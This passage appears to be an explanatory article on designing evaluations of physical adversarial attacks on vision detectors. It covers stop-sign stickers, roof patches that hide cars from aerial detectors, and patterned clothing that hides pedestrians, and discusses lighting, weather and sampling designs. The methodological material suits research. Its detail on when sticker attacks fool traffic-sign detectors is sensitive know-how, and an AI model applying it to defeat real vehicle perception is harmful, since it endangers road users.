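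If someone puts matt black and white stickers on this sign, the white stickers will be 1,000 times darker at night than the letters and 180 times darker than the red background. At an exposure that suits the sign, all the stickers will look black, so the daytime pattern becomes a set of dark silhouettes. The silhouettes might still fool a model, but a daytime sweep can't show whether they do. The result also depends on what the stickers are made of, so the tester needs to record the material.

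A camera flash is not a good substitute for headlights. Reflective sheeting returns much less light to the camera as the angle at the sign between the light source and the camera grows, even by a degree or two. If a car's camera is 0.7 metres above its headlights, this angle is about 0.7 degrees at 200 feet and 3.3 degrees at 40 feet. For a phone with its flash 1 centimetre from the lens, it is about 0.05 degrees at 40 feet. The sheeting will therefore look much brighter relative to matt stickers in the phone's photos than in the car camera's images.

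Street lamps light a sign from above, so little of the retroreflected light reaches the camera, and the sign and the stickers look more alike than they do in headlights. "Night" can mean street lamps, headlights or a mixture of the two. A stop sign printed on paper is also a poor clean control in headlights, because it lacks the retroreflective sheeting that makes a real sign easy to see.

### Low sun, moving shadows and seasons

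When the sun is low behind a sign, the sign's face is in shade and the bright sky may make the camera shorten its exposure, so the sign looks very dark. When the sun is low behind the camera, it lights the face directly. Sunlight entering the lens from the side scatters inside it and lowers the contrast of the whole picture. A sign that faces east is lit from the front in the morning and from behind in the evening, and a sign that faces west is the reverse. A tester who reports the time of day therefore also needs to report which way the sign faced.

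Shadows move fast enough to affect a single sweep. The sun crosses the sky at about 15 degrees an hour, so the shadow of a branch 5 metres from a sign moves across it at about 2 centimetres a minute and would cross a 76-centimetre stop sign in about 35 minutes. If a tester takes 15 photographs of the clean sign at one-minute intervals, then repeats the sequence from the same positions with the altered sign, the shadow will have moved about 33 centimetres between the two photographs of each pair, and the controls will no longer match.

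Seasons change the height of the sun and the background behind a sign, which may be green leaves in July and bare branches or grey sky in January. In one *AdvScene* test, moving a patch to a different scene nearly eliminated targeted success. A change of background can therefore matter, although a new season changes less than a new scene does.

*Dynamic Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems* describes outdoor tests at several times of day but gives no success rate for any of those times. The researchers displayed patches on a seven-inch screen on the side of a small robot car, to make a detector label a separate traffic sign as a stop sign. They plot the outdoor results against distance and show pictures of successful attacks at different times, but readers can't tell from these whether the patches work more often in the morning than at noon.

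These tests also provide little evidence about printed objects. In the main experiment, patches that changed with the car's position succeeded in 18% to 39.9% of frames, depending on the sign, but printed patches succeeded in only 1.3% to 3%. Rates that low would make it hard to measure any further loss caused by the time of day.

### Sun and shade from the air

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) made a real comparison of sun and shade in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*. They tried to hide cars from a version of YOLOv3 trained on overhead pictures. They put a printed patch about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on a car's roof, or laid three long strips on the ground around it. They filmed a side street from a tenth floor, 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres.

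They divided the detector's average score for the car with the patch by its average score without one, so lower values mean a stronger attack. These are the results for roof patches on stationary cars:

| Car | Street, sun | Street, shade | Car park, sun | Car park, shade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 0.251 | 0.255 | 0.509 | no result |
| White | 0.285 | 0.197 | 0.746 | no result |
| Blue | no result | no result | no result | 0.208 |

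Du and colleagues say they left out some combinations of conditions because of cost and because they could not control the environment. A drone flight, for example, needed people to carry it out and approval from the civil aviation authority.

Only the street results allow a direct comparison of sun and shade. Shade made almost no difference on the grey car, but it strengthened the attack on the white one. Two cars are too few to establish a general rule.

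Changing the scene affected the score ratio much more than changing the light. In the sun, the white car's ratio was 0.285 on the street and 0.746 in the car park. The two scenes differed in camera height and background, and also in the patch, because the researchers computed a separate one for each scene. If the detector's score for the clean white car was about 0.9, as it was for cars in their example pictures, a ratio of 0.746 would leave an average score of 0.67. That is well above a cut-off of 0.5, so the detector would still find the car in most frames.

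*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, published in June 2026, repeats these results in its own physical table and cites Du and colleagues. The repeated results include the three car-park scores discussed in the section on lighting. The frame totals, 5,225 for the street and 2,126 for the car park, also match exactly. The two papers therefore report the same physical experiment, which dates from 2021.

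### Weather added by software

Neither aerial study filmed its patches in rain, fog or snow. Du and colleagues instead pasted patches into photographs and used software to change the sunlight or add snow, rain, fog or autumn leaves. They measured the average share by which each patch lowered the detector's score:

| Scene and patch | Optimised patch, ordinary pictures | Optimised patch, added weather | Random patch, ordinary pictures | Random patch, added weather |
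|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street, on the roof | 71% | 62% | 29% | 30% |
| Street, around the car | 81% | 71% | 22% | 29% |
| Car park, on the roof | 88% | 77% | 51% | 29% |

The added weather weakened all three optimised patches by about 10 percentage points, but we can't tell whether it made the pattern itself more or less important without comparing them with random patches. On the street, the gap between the roof patch and a random one shrank from 42 points to 31 in the added weather. In the car park, the gap grew from 37 points to 47, because the random patch weakened even more than the roof patch.

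The 2026 study ran a similar digital test and also measured how well the detector worked without a patch. Without one, adding weather to the pictures reduced the detector's mean average precision from 56.22% to 34.15%. An optimised patch on the roof reduced it to 5.98% in ordinary pictures and 7.07% in pictures with added weather. These final scores are almost the same, but the patch removed about 50 percentage points in ordinary pictures and only 27 in those with added weather, because the weather had already lowered the score.

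Both studies also tested whether it helps to simulate weather while computing a patch. Du and colleagues found that it made patches weaker, even in pictures with added weather, and called this a curious result. The 2026 study reaches the same conclusion from the fall in the detector's scores, but its precision figures support the opposite conclusion. The study compared three patch layouts, each tested with and without added weather, and in all six comparisons the detector's precision was lower for patches computed with simulated weather. For strips around the car, for instance, it was 4.93% with simulated weather and 7.46% without. Whether simulating weather helps therefore depends on how the tester measures success, and the study's firm conclusion that it doesn't is hard to justify.

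The software effects are also crude. In the 2026 study, the program chose with equal probability among brightening, darkening, snow, rain, fog, autumn colours and no change. Its snow lightened the darker pixels but did not cover the roof. Its rain added grey streaks, blurred the picture and cut brightness by 30%, but left out the reflections from a wet patch. Its fog added translucent white circles and blur. A single average over the seven options can't show which of them weakened the patches. The researchers acknowledge that they also left out moving shadows and partial shading by buildings and trees.

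### Does bad weather help or hinder an attack?

Testing only in clear weather can make an attack look stronger or weaker than it would be over a whole year. If fog hides the pattern but the model can still recognise the sign, the test overstates the attack. But fog can also lower the model's confidence in the sign so much that a weak pattern causes an error, in which case the test understates the attack.

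*AdvSerial* gives enough figures to separate some of these effects. Its researchers computed clothing patterns to hide pedestrians and tested them in five weather conditions, using the simulator-based framework *PADetBench* from Lian and colleagues. They report their physical experiments separately, so the weather was almost certainly simulated. These are the results for the pattern computed against YOLOv2:

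| Condition | Missed without the pattern | Missed with the pattern | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny day | 5.56% | 41.67% | 36 |
| Hard rain | 6.94% | 43.06% | 36 |
| Foggy rain | 13.89% | 59.44% | 46 |
| Fog | 26.39% | 69.44% | 43 |
| Clear night | 30.56% | 79.17% | 49 |

The researchers report that the attack's success was strongly linked to the weather and was highest in poor visibility. The pattern's raw success rate was 37.5 percentage points higher at night than in sunshine, but two-thirds of that gap disappears when we subtract the failures that occurred without the pattern.

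As in the grey-patch example, though, subtraction may understate the pattern's effect. At night, the detector found 69.44% of pedestrians without the pattern. The pattern hid at least 48.61% of all pedestrians, or 70% of those the detector would otherwise have found. This minimum assumes that the detector also missed with the pattern every pedestrian it missed without it. For a sunny day, the share is between 38% and 44%. The pattern therefore hid a larger share of detectable pedestrians at night, regardless of how much the two sets of misses overlapped.

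Wearing any unusual clothing at night might cause some of that increase. The weather test had no plain or random patterns as controls, so it can't rule this out. The researchers did use such controls in their main digital test, where white, grey and random clothing caused YOLOv2 to miss about 13% to 17% of pedestrians by the usual standard for matching boxes.

The sample is also smaller than it looks. The researchers used 3,600 images per pattern, or 720 in each condition if they divided them equally. With 720 independent images, we would expect about one in ten of the reported rates to be an exact multiple of 1/72, but 26 of the 30 are. Most likely, the images came in groups of about ten that almost always gave the same result, so the researchers tested only about 72 distinct views in each condition. The attack's success rates in sunshine and in hard rain would then differ by only one view.

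Compared with a sunny day, rain lowered the success rate for three of the five patterns and raised it for the other two. Fog raised the rate for all five, but it also made the detector miss almost five times as many ordinary pedestrians.

The weather labels also don't specify how dense the fog was. The detector missed 26.39% of ordinary pedestrians in fog but only 13.89% in foggy rain. Adding rain to the same fog should not make people easier to detect, so the simulated fog was probably thinner in the second condition. The camera was 8 to 12 metres from the pedestrians, where fog with a visibility of 100 metres would leave 63% to 73% of the contrast. Reporting the visibility for each condition would let others judge how severe the test was, as a lux reading does for light.

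In the physical experiments, the researchers compared only good and poor lighting. A person walked between 5 and 30 metres from the camera, with and without the patterned clothing. In poor light, the detectors' reliable range for ordinary clothing shrank by 2 to 5 metres, and the pattern made them fail at still shorter distances. If a test used the same maximum distance in both lights, the detectors would therefore miss a person in ordinary clothing at more positions in poor light. Unless the tester repeats the ordinary-clothing controls in each light, those failures will make the pattern look more effective in poor light.

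## How can a limited number of photographs cover more conditions?

A full grid with seven distances, five viewing angles, three elevation angles, four light levels and three kinds of weather has 7 × 5 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 1,260 conditions. Photographing a clean sign, a plain-patch control and the adversarial object in each condition would take 3,780 photographs, or 63 hours at one a minute, not counting time spent waiting for rain. *AdvScene* describes repeating an experiment this densely as laborious, hard to reproduce and often unsafe on roads. Most testers can cover only a few dozen conditions, so they have to choose which ones.

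Which conditions to photograph depends on what the tester wants to know. To estimate average success in use, the tester needs conditions in proportion to how often real cameras meet them. For worst-case success, a defender wants to know whether the attack works reliably under at least one condition, because an attacker may be able to choose the place and time. The test therefore has to include unusual combinations of conditions, however rare. To find the boundary of the operational envelope, the tester needs photographs taken under closely spaced conditions on either side of the point where the attack stops working.

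No single set of 35 photographs does all three jobs well.

### A full grid over fewer factors

The simplest way to limit the number of photographs is to vary only distance and viewing angle, which takes 7 × 5 = 35 conditions. Testing every combination shows whether the effect of angle depends on distance, but if every photograph is taken on a dry, cloudy day, the test gives no information about rain or darkness.

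The tester could instead keep all five factors and test only two values of each, for 32 conditions. This covers combinations of extremes but nothing in between, and each further factor doubles the number of conditions. The usual solution is to test a carefully chosen fraction of the combinations, as described in *Fractional factorial designs*, a page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

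Even a small full grid can find effects that a tester would miss by changing one factor at a time. In the tabletop test by Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero, these are the numbers of frames, out of 500, in which the detector found the vase 15 inches behind their highest-scoring patch:

| Patch position | Halogen bulb | LED |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | 0 | 0 |
| Slightly to the right | 0 | 479 |

A tester who started with the vase in the centre under the halogen bulb, then changed only the bulb or only the position, would have recorded a perfect attack each time. Changing both made the patch nearly useless. The perfect results under the halogen bulb are weaker evidence that the patch worked, because the detector often missed the bare vase under that bulb too. Under the LED, it found the bare vase in all 500 frames, but the researchers recorded that control only with the vase in the centre.

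### Random sampling

A tester can also choose conditions at random. If the chance of choosing each condition matches how often it occurs in use, the share of photographs in which the attack succeeds estimates its average success rate in use. The precision of the estimate depends on the number of photographs, and hardly at all on whether there are 1,260 possible conditions or a million. With 35 independently chosen photographs and a true success rate of 50%, the estimate will usually fall within about 17 percentage points of the true rate.

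Random sampling also makes it easy to calculate the risk of missing something. If a region has probability *q* of being drawn each time, the chance that *n* independent views all miss it is

$$P(\text{miss}) = (1-q)^n$$

For a region that holds 10% of the conditions, with every condition equally likely, 20 views give 0.9 to the power 20, or about 12%. It takes 29 views to bring the chance below 5%. Smaller regions need far more:

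| Number of views | Region holding 10% | Region holding 5% | Region holding 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.2% | 35.8% | 81.8% |
| 29 | 4.7% | 22.6% | 74.7% |
| 59 | 0.2% | 4.8% | 55.3% |
| 299 | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 5.0% |

A sample that draws views in proportion to how often cameras see them is poor at finding the worst case. If steep views at night make up 1% of what cameras see, 59 random views will probably include none of them. Testers can instead use stratified sampling. They draw a set number of views from each group, such as night and day, and then weight each group's success rate by how common the group is.

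The formula also assumes that the views are independent. Twenty photographs taken from random positions on one afternoon all share that afternoon's weather, so for weather they count as little more than one photograph.

### Spreading the sample evenly

Random draws can leave gaps in the conditions covered. McKay, Beckman and Conover (1979) compared random, stratified and Latin hypercube sampling as ways to choose inputs for a computer model. To plan 35 photographs with Latin hypercube sampling, the tester divides each factor's range into 35 equal bands and uses every band exactly once, pairing the bands of different factors at random. A range from 5 to 40 feet then gets one photograph in every one-foot band, and a range from 0 to 60 degrees gets one in every band of about 1.7 degrees.

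A Latin hypercube spreads views evenly over each factor separately, so it can still miss combinations of factors. If 35 views were drawn independently and uniformly at random over the distance and angle ranges, there would be a 24% chance that none combined the farthest fifth of the distances with the steepest fifth of the angles. With a Latin hypercube of the same size, the chance would still be 18%.

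For lighting, bands with equal ratios of illuminance would spread the photographs more usefully than bands of equal width. If the tester divides 0 to 100,000 lux into 35 equal bands, only one photograph will come from below about 2,900 lux, and it will have to cover dusk, street lamps and headlights. Weather comes in three separate states rather than a continuous range, so the tester would divide the photographs among them as 12, 12 and 11.

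Testers often want to know how an object performs on average over a wide range of distances and angles. A Latin hypercube suits this question, but no physical-attack study seems to have used one.

### Covering every pair

Software testers face a similar problem, because a program may fail only under a particular combination of settings. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a NIST guide, describes covering arrays, which are lists of tests that include every combination of values for any two factors, or any three, and so on, at least once. In its example, an application has to run on 72 possible combinations of operating system, browser and other components, and a pairwise array covers every pair of values in ten tests.

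The five factors in the sign example have 188 pairs of values. Each photograph has only one distance and one angle, so covering the 7 × 5 pairs of distance and angle takes at least 35 photographs. Colbourn, a specialist in these designs, gives the general rule that covering all pairs takes at least as many photographs as the product of the numbers of values in the two factors with the most values, and covering all triples takes at least the product for the top three.

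Here 35 is enough. Number the distances *i* from 0 to 6 and the angles *j* from 0 to 4, and photograph all 35 combinations. Then choose the other three factors by dividing by 5 and taking the remainder:

$$\text{light: } i+j \qquad \text{elevation: } i+2j \qquad \text{weather: } i+3j \pmod 5$$

For distance 4 and angle 3, the remainders are 2, 0 and 3. Each formula gives five possible remainders, so the tester assigns two of them to the same light level. The tester likewise divides the five remainders among the three elevations, and among the three kinds of weather.

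Kuhn, Kacker and Lei point out in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* that a tester can measure the coverage of any set of tests, however it was chosen. The 35-condition grid that varies only distance and angle covers 74 of the 188 pairs of settings, or 39%. Thirty-five random conditions would cover about 81% on average, and the pairwise design covers all 188.

But pairwise coverage does not guarantee that every combination of three factors is tested. Distance, angle and light have 140 combinations, and the 35 photographs include a quarter of them. Covering every three-way combination would take at least 140 photographs. With fewer, a test can miss a failure. For example, a pairwise design for the vase's five distances, two bulbs and two positions needs ten conditions, two at each distance. At 15 inches, these could be the centre with the halogen bulb and the right with the LED, or the centre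 with the LED and the right with the halogen bulb. The first pair would reveal the patch's failure in 479 frames, but the second would miss it because it would record no detections.

Kuhn and colleagues warn that pairwise tests may miss 10% to 40% or more of the bugs in software. In one NASA application, a single value was enough to trigger 67% of failures, combinations of up to two values accounted for 93%, and combinations of up to three accounted for 98%. There is no good reason to expect the same percentages for a vision model, because its errors can depend on small changes in a continuous view.

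How a tester defines the factors also changes the guarantee, as *M$^3$-Test* (2026) notes in a study of models that answer questions about pictures. If the tester merges light and weather into one factor with 12 values, every distance must appear with every combination of light and weather, and the minimum number of photographs rises from 35 to 12 × 7 = 84. Some of those combinations, such as full sun in thick fog, almost never occur, so the tester should remove them before making the design.

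Coverage is only a means of finding errors, so *M$^3$-Test* judges a set of tests by the failures it exposes on requests that the model handles correctly in their original form. The clean control follows the same logic. No physical-attack study seems to have used a covering array. A tester who used one could not treat the resulting success rate as the average in use, because the array gives rare pairs of conditions far more weight than they have on the road.

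### Searching for the boundary

In all the designs so far, the tester can choose the conditions before seeing any results. Adaptive sampling uses each result to choose the next photograph. Suppose an attack works at 10 feet and fails at 40 feet. The tester tries 25 feet, then keeps testing the middle of whichever half contains the change. Five photographs narrow the range containing the change from 30 feet to just under 1 foot, whereas a sweep at one-foot intervals would need 29.

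This search works if the attack does not start working again after it first fails. At 15 degrees, Eykholt and colleagues' abstract stickers failed at 10 and 15 feet but worked again at 20, so a search between 5 and 15 feet would find one boundary and miss the success at 20. Close to the boundary, camera noise can change the result from one photograph to the next, so the tester should move the camera away, set it up again and repeat the last few photographs. The share of successful photographs does not measure the attack's average success rate, because the search deliberately collects borderline cases.

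No physical-attack study seems to have mapped a boundary in this way either. The closest work tests self-driving cars in simulation. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) notes that covering arrays can miss faults that depend on a combination of more factors than the array covers, so testers typically use them to supplement other techniques, such as random testing. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) describes using a covering array for the discrete factors and a guided search for failures over the continuous ones. The same division would suit tests of a sign, with an array to choose the weather and light and a search to vary the distance.

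| Design | Conditions in the example | Best use | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full grid of distance and angle | 35 | How those two factors act together | Effects of elevation, light and weather |
| Random sampling | Any number | Average success in use | Rare conditions |
| Latin hypercube | Any number | Average success over wide ranges | Particular combinations |
| Pairwise covering design | At least 35 | Looking for unexpected successes | Effects that need three factors, and values between those chosen |
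| Adaptive sampling | Depends on the results | The boundary | Separate regions of success |

### Testing from views that played no part in the design

A well-spread sample of views can still overstate an attack's success if the designer computed the pattern for those same views. In *VIPA*, Han, Deng and Huang (2026) used different viewpoints to compute and test their patterns. They used a projector to shine faint patterns onto objects such as an envelope, so that classifiers would mislabel them. They photographed each scene from 18 viewpoints to build a simulation, computed the pattern for those 18, and tested it with a real camera from 20 other viewpoints, which they describe as randomly sampled.

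Across five scenes and three classifiers, the untargeted attack succeeded 74.9% of the time and the targeted attack 32.0%. The best of the earlier methods tested reached 58.3% and 18.8%. Because the attack uses projected light, these rates are weak evidence about printed signs, but a tester could use the same procedure for a print.

They also varied the number of viewpoints used to compute the pattern, again testing from 20 others:

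| Viewpoints used to compute the pattern | Untargeted success | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.7% | 10.2% |
| 5 | 68.5% | 20.7% |
| 9 | 79.3% | 29.4% |
| 12 | 82.8% | 38.9% |
| 18 | 90.9% | 51.5% |

More viewpoints clearly helped. But the untargeted rate in the last row is 16 percentage points higher than in the main experiment, which used the same number of viewpoints. Han and colleagues had dismantled the original scenes and built three new ones, which probably explains most of the difference. Photographing an envelope from twenty random viewpoints reduces the uncertainty about viewpoint, but not about how well the attack would work on another object.

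They published all 20 test positions for the untargeted attack on the envelope. The camera was 0.63 to 0.75 metres away and 10 to 57 degrees to one side, so the sample contains no head-on view and almost no change in distance. They say the projector limited the test views to the 180-degree space in front of the scene. If they had drawn horizontal angles evenly from that range, all 20 would fall within 57 degrees of head-on only about once in 10,000 tries. The sample must have favoured the middle of the range, so its success rate shouldn't be extended to steeper views.

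The untargeted rate may also include errors that the projection did not cause. Han and colleagues took each object's true label from a majority vote over views under plain grey light, then counted every test view. If a classifier's label at one of those positions already differed from the majority label under grey light, that position could count as a success.

Separate test views are also necessary when a tester chooses among finished patterns. For example, if 100 patterns each work in half of all views and the tester keeps the one that does best on 20 random views, there is an 88% chance that it will score at least 15 out of 20. It would still work in only half of new views. A tester therefore needs one set of views for computing patterns, another for choosing between them and a third for the published result. *AdvScene* similarly uses separate views to build its reconstructions, to calibrate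 them and to measure the attack.

### A plan for one roadside sign

Suppose a tester wants to know how well stickers on a stop sign hide it from a detector in cars approaching at 30 mph. The tester doesn't change the stickers, the detector or the 0.5 cut-off once the test begins, and someone who didn't design the stickers chooses the positions.

Much of the 1,260-condition grid is unnecessary here. The sign's centre is about 4 feet above a car's camera, so at distances of 40 feet or more the elevation angle is below 6 degrees and doesn't need to be varied separately. The distance and the lane determine the viewing angle, which never exceeds 37 degrees at these distances if the lanes put the camera 12 or 24 feet to the side of the sign. Light and weather can be reduced to six real situations: sun on the sign's face, sun behind the sign, dry cloud, daytime rain, a dry night with headlights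 and a wet night with headlights.

That leaves five distances (40, 80, 120, 160 and 200 feet), two lanes and six situations, or 60 conditions. A pairwise design would need only 30, but the tester would still have to visit in all six situations. Moving a tripod takes a minute, while waiting for a wet night may take weeks, so the tester might as well photograph all ten positions on each visit.

| Purpose | Conditions | How to choose them |
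|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 60 | All ten positions on one visit in each situation |
| Boundary | About 36 | On the same visit, halve the gap between a success and a failure three times in each lane |
| Average in use | 60 | Ten random positions in each situation, on a different day |

These 156 conditions take 468 photographs if each is photographed three times: with a clean sign, with plain stickers of the same size and shape, and with the adversarial stickers. The boundary search assumes one change per lane. If a lane has more than one, the tester should search for each, and if it has none, the boundary lies outside the range.

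To estimate the average success rate, the tester calculates the success rate of the random views in each situation and weights it by how often cars pass the sign in that situation. With equal weights and independent views, the estimate would be accurate to within about 13 percentage points either way. The real uncertainty is larger because each situation has only one day of random views. To estimate the worst case, the tester finds the conditions where the adversarial stickers lower the score most compared with the plain ones, and repeats them on another day because the most extreme of 156 results may be partly due to chance.

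The published table should have a row for every condition, including failures and any planned condition that the tester could not photograph. These eight rows are invented. The last three columns give the detector's confidence in the stop sign:

| Chosen by | Distance | Angle | Light on the sign | Weather | Clean sign | Plain stickers | Adversarial stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 40 feet | 17° | 52,000 lux, sun on face | Dry | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
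| Grid | 80 feet | 9° | 51,000 lux, sun on face | Dry | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| Grid | 120 feet | 6° | 53,000 lux, sun on face | Dry | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Search | 100 feet | 7° | 50,000 lux, sun on face | Dry | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.47 |
| Search | 110 feet | 6° | 50,000 lux, sun on face | Dry | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| Search | 105 feet | 7° | 51,000 lux, sun on face | Dry | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| Random | 137 feet | 10° | 4,200 lux, overcast | Rain | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
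| Random | 183 feet | 4° | 9 lux, headlights | Dry night | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.22 |

In sunshine, the stickers stop working somewhere between 100 and 105 feet, although the scores of 0.47 and 0.52 are close enough to the cut-off that those tests need repeating. In the rain, plain stickers also prevent the detector from finding the sign, so the tester can't attribute the failure to the adversarial pattern. At night, the detector misses even the clean sign from 183 feet, so the tester excludes that row from the attack success rate but keeps it in the table.
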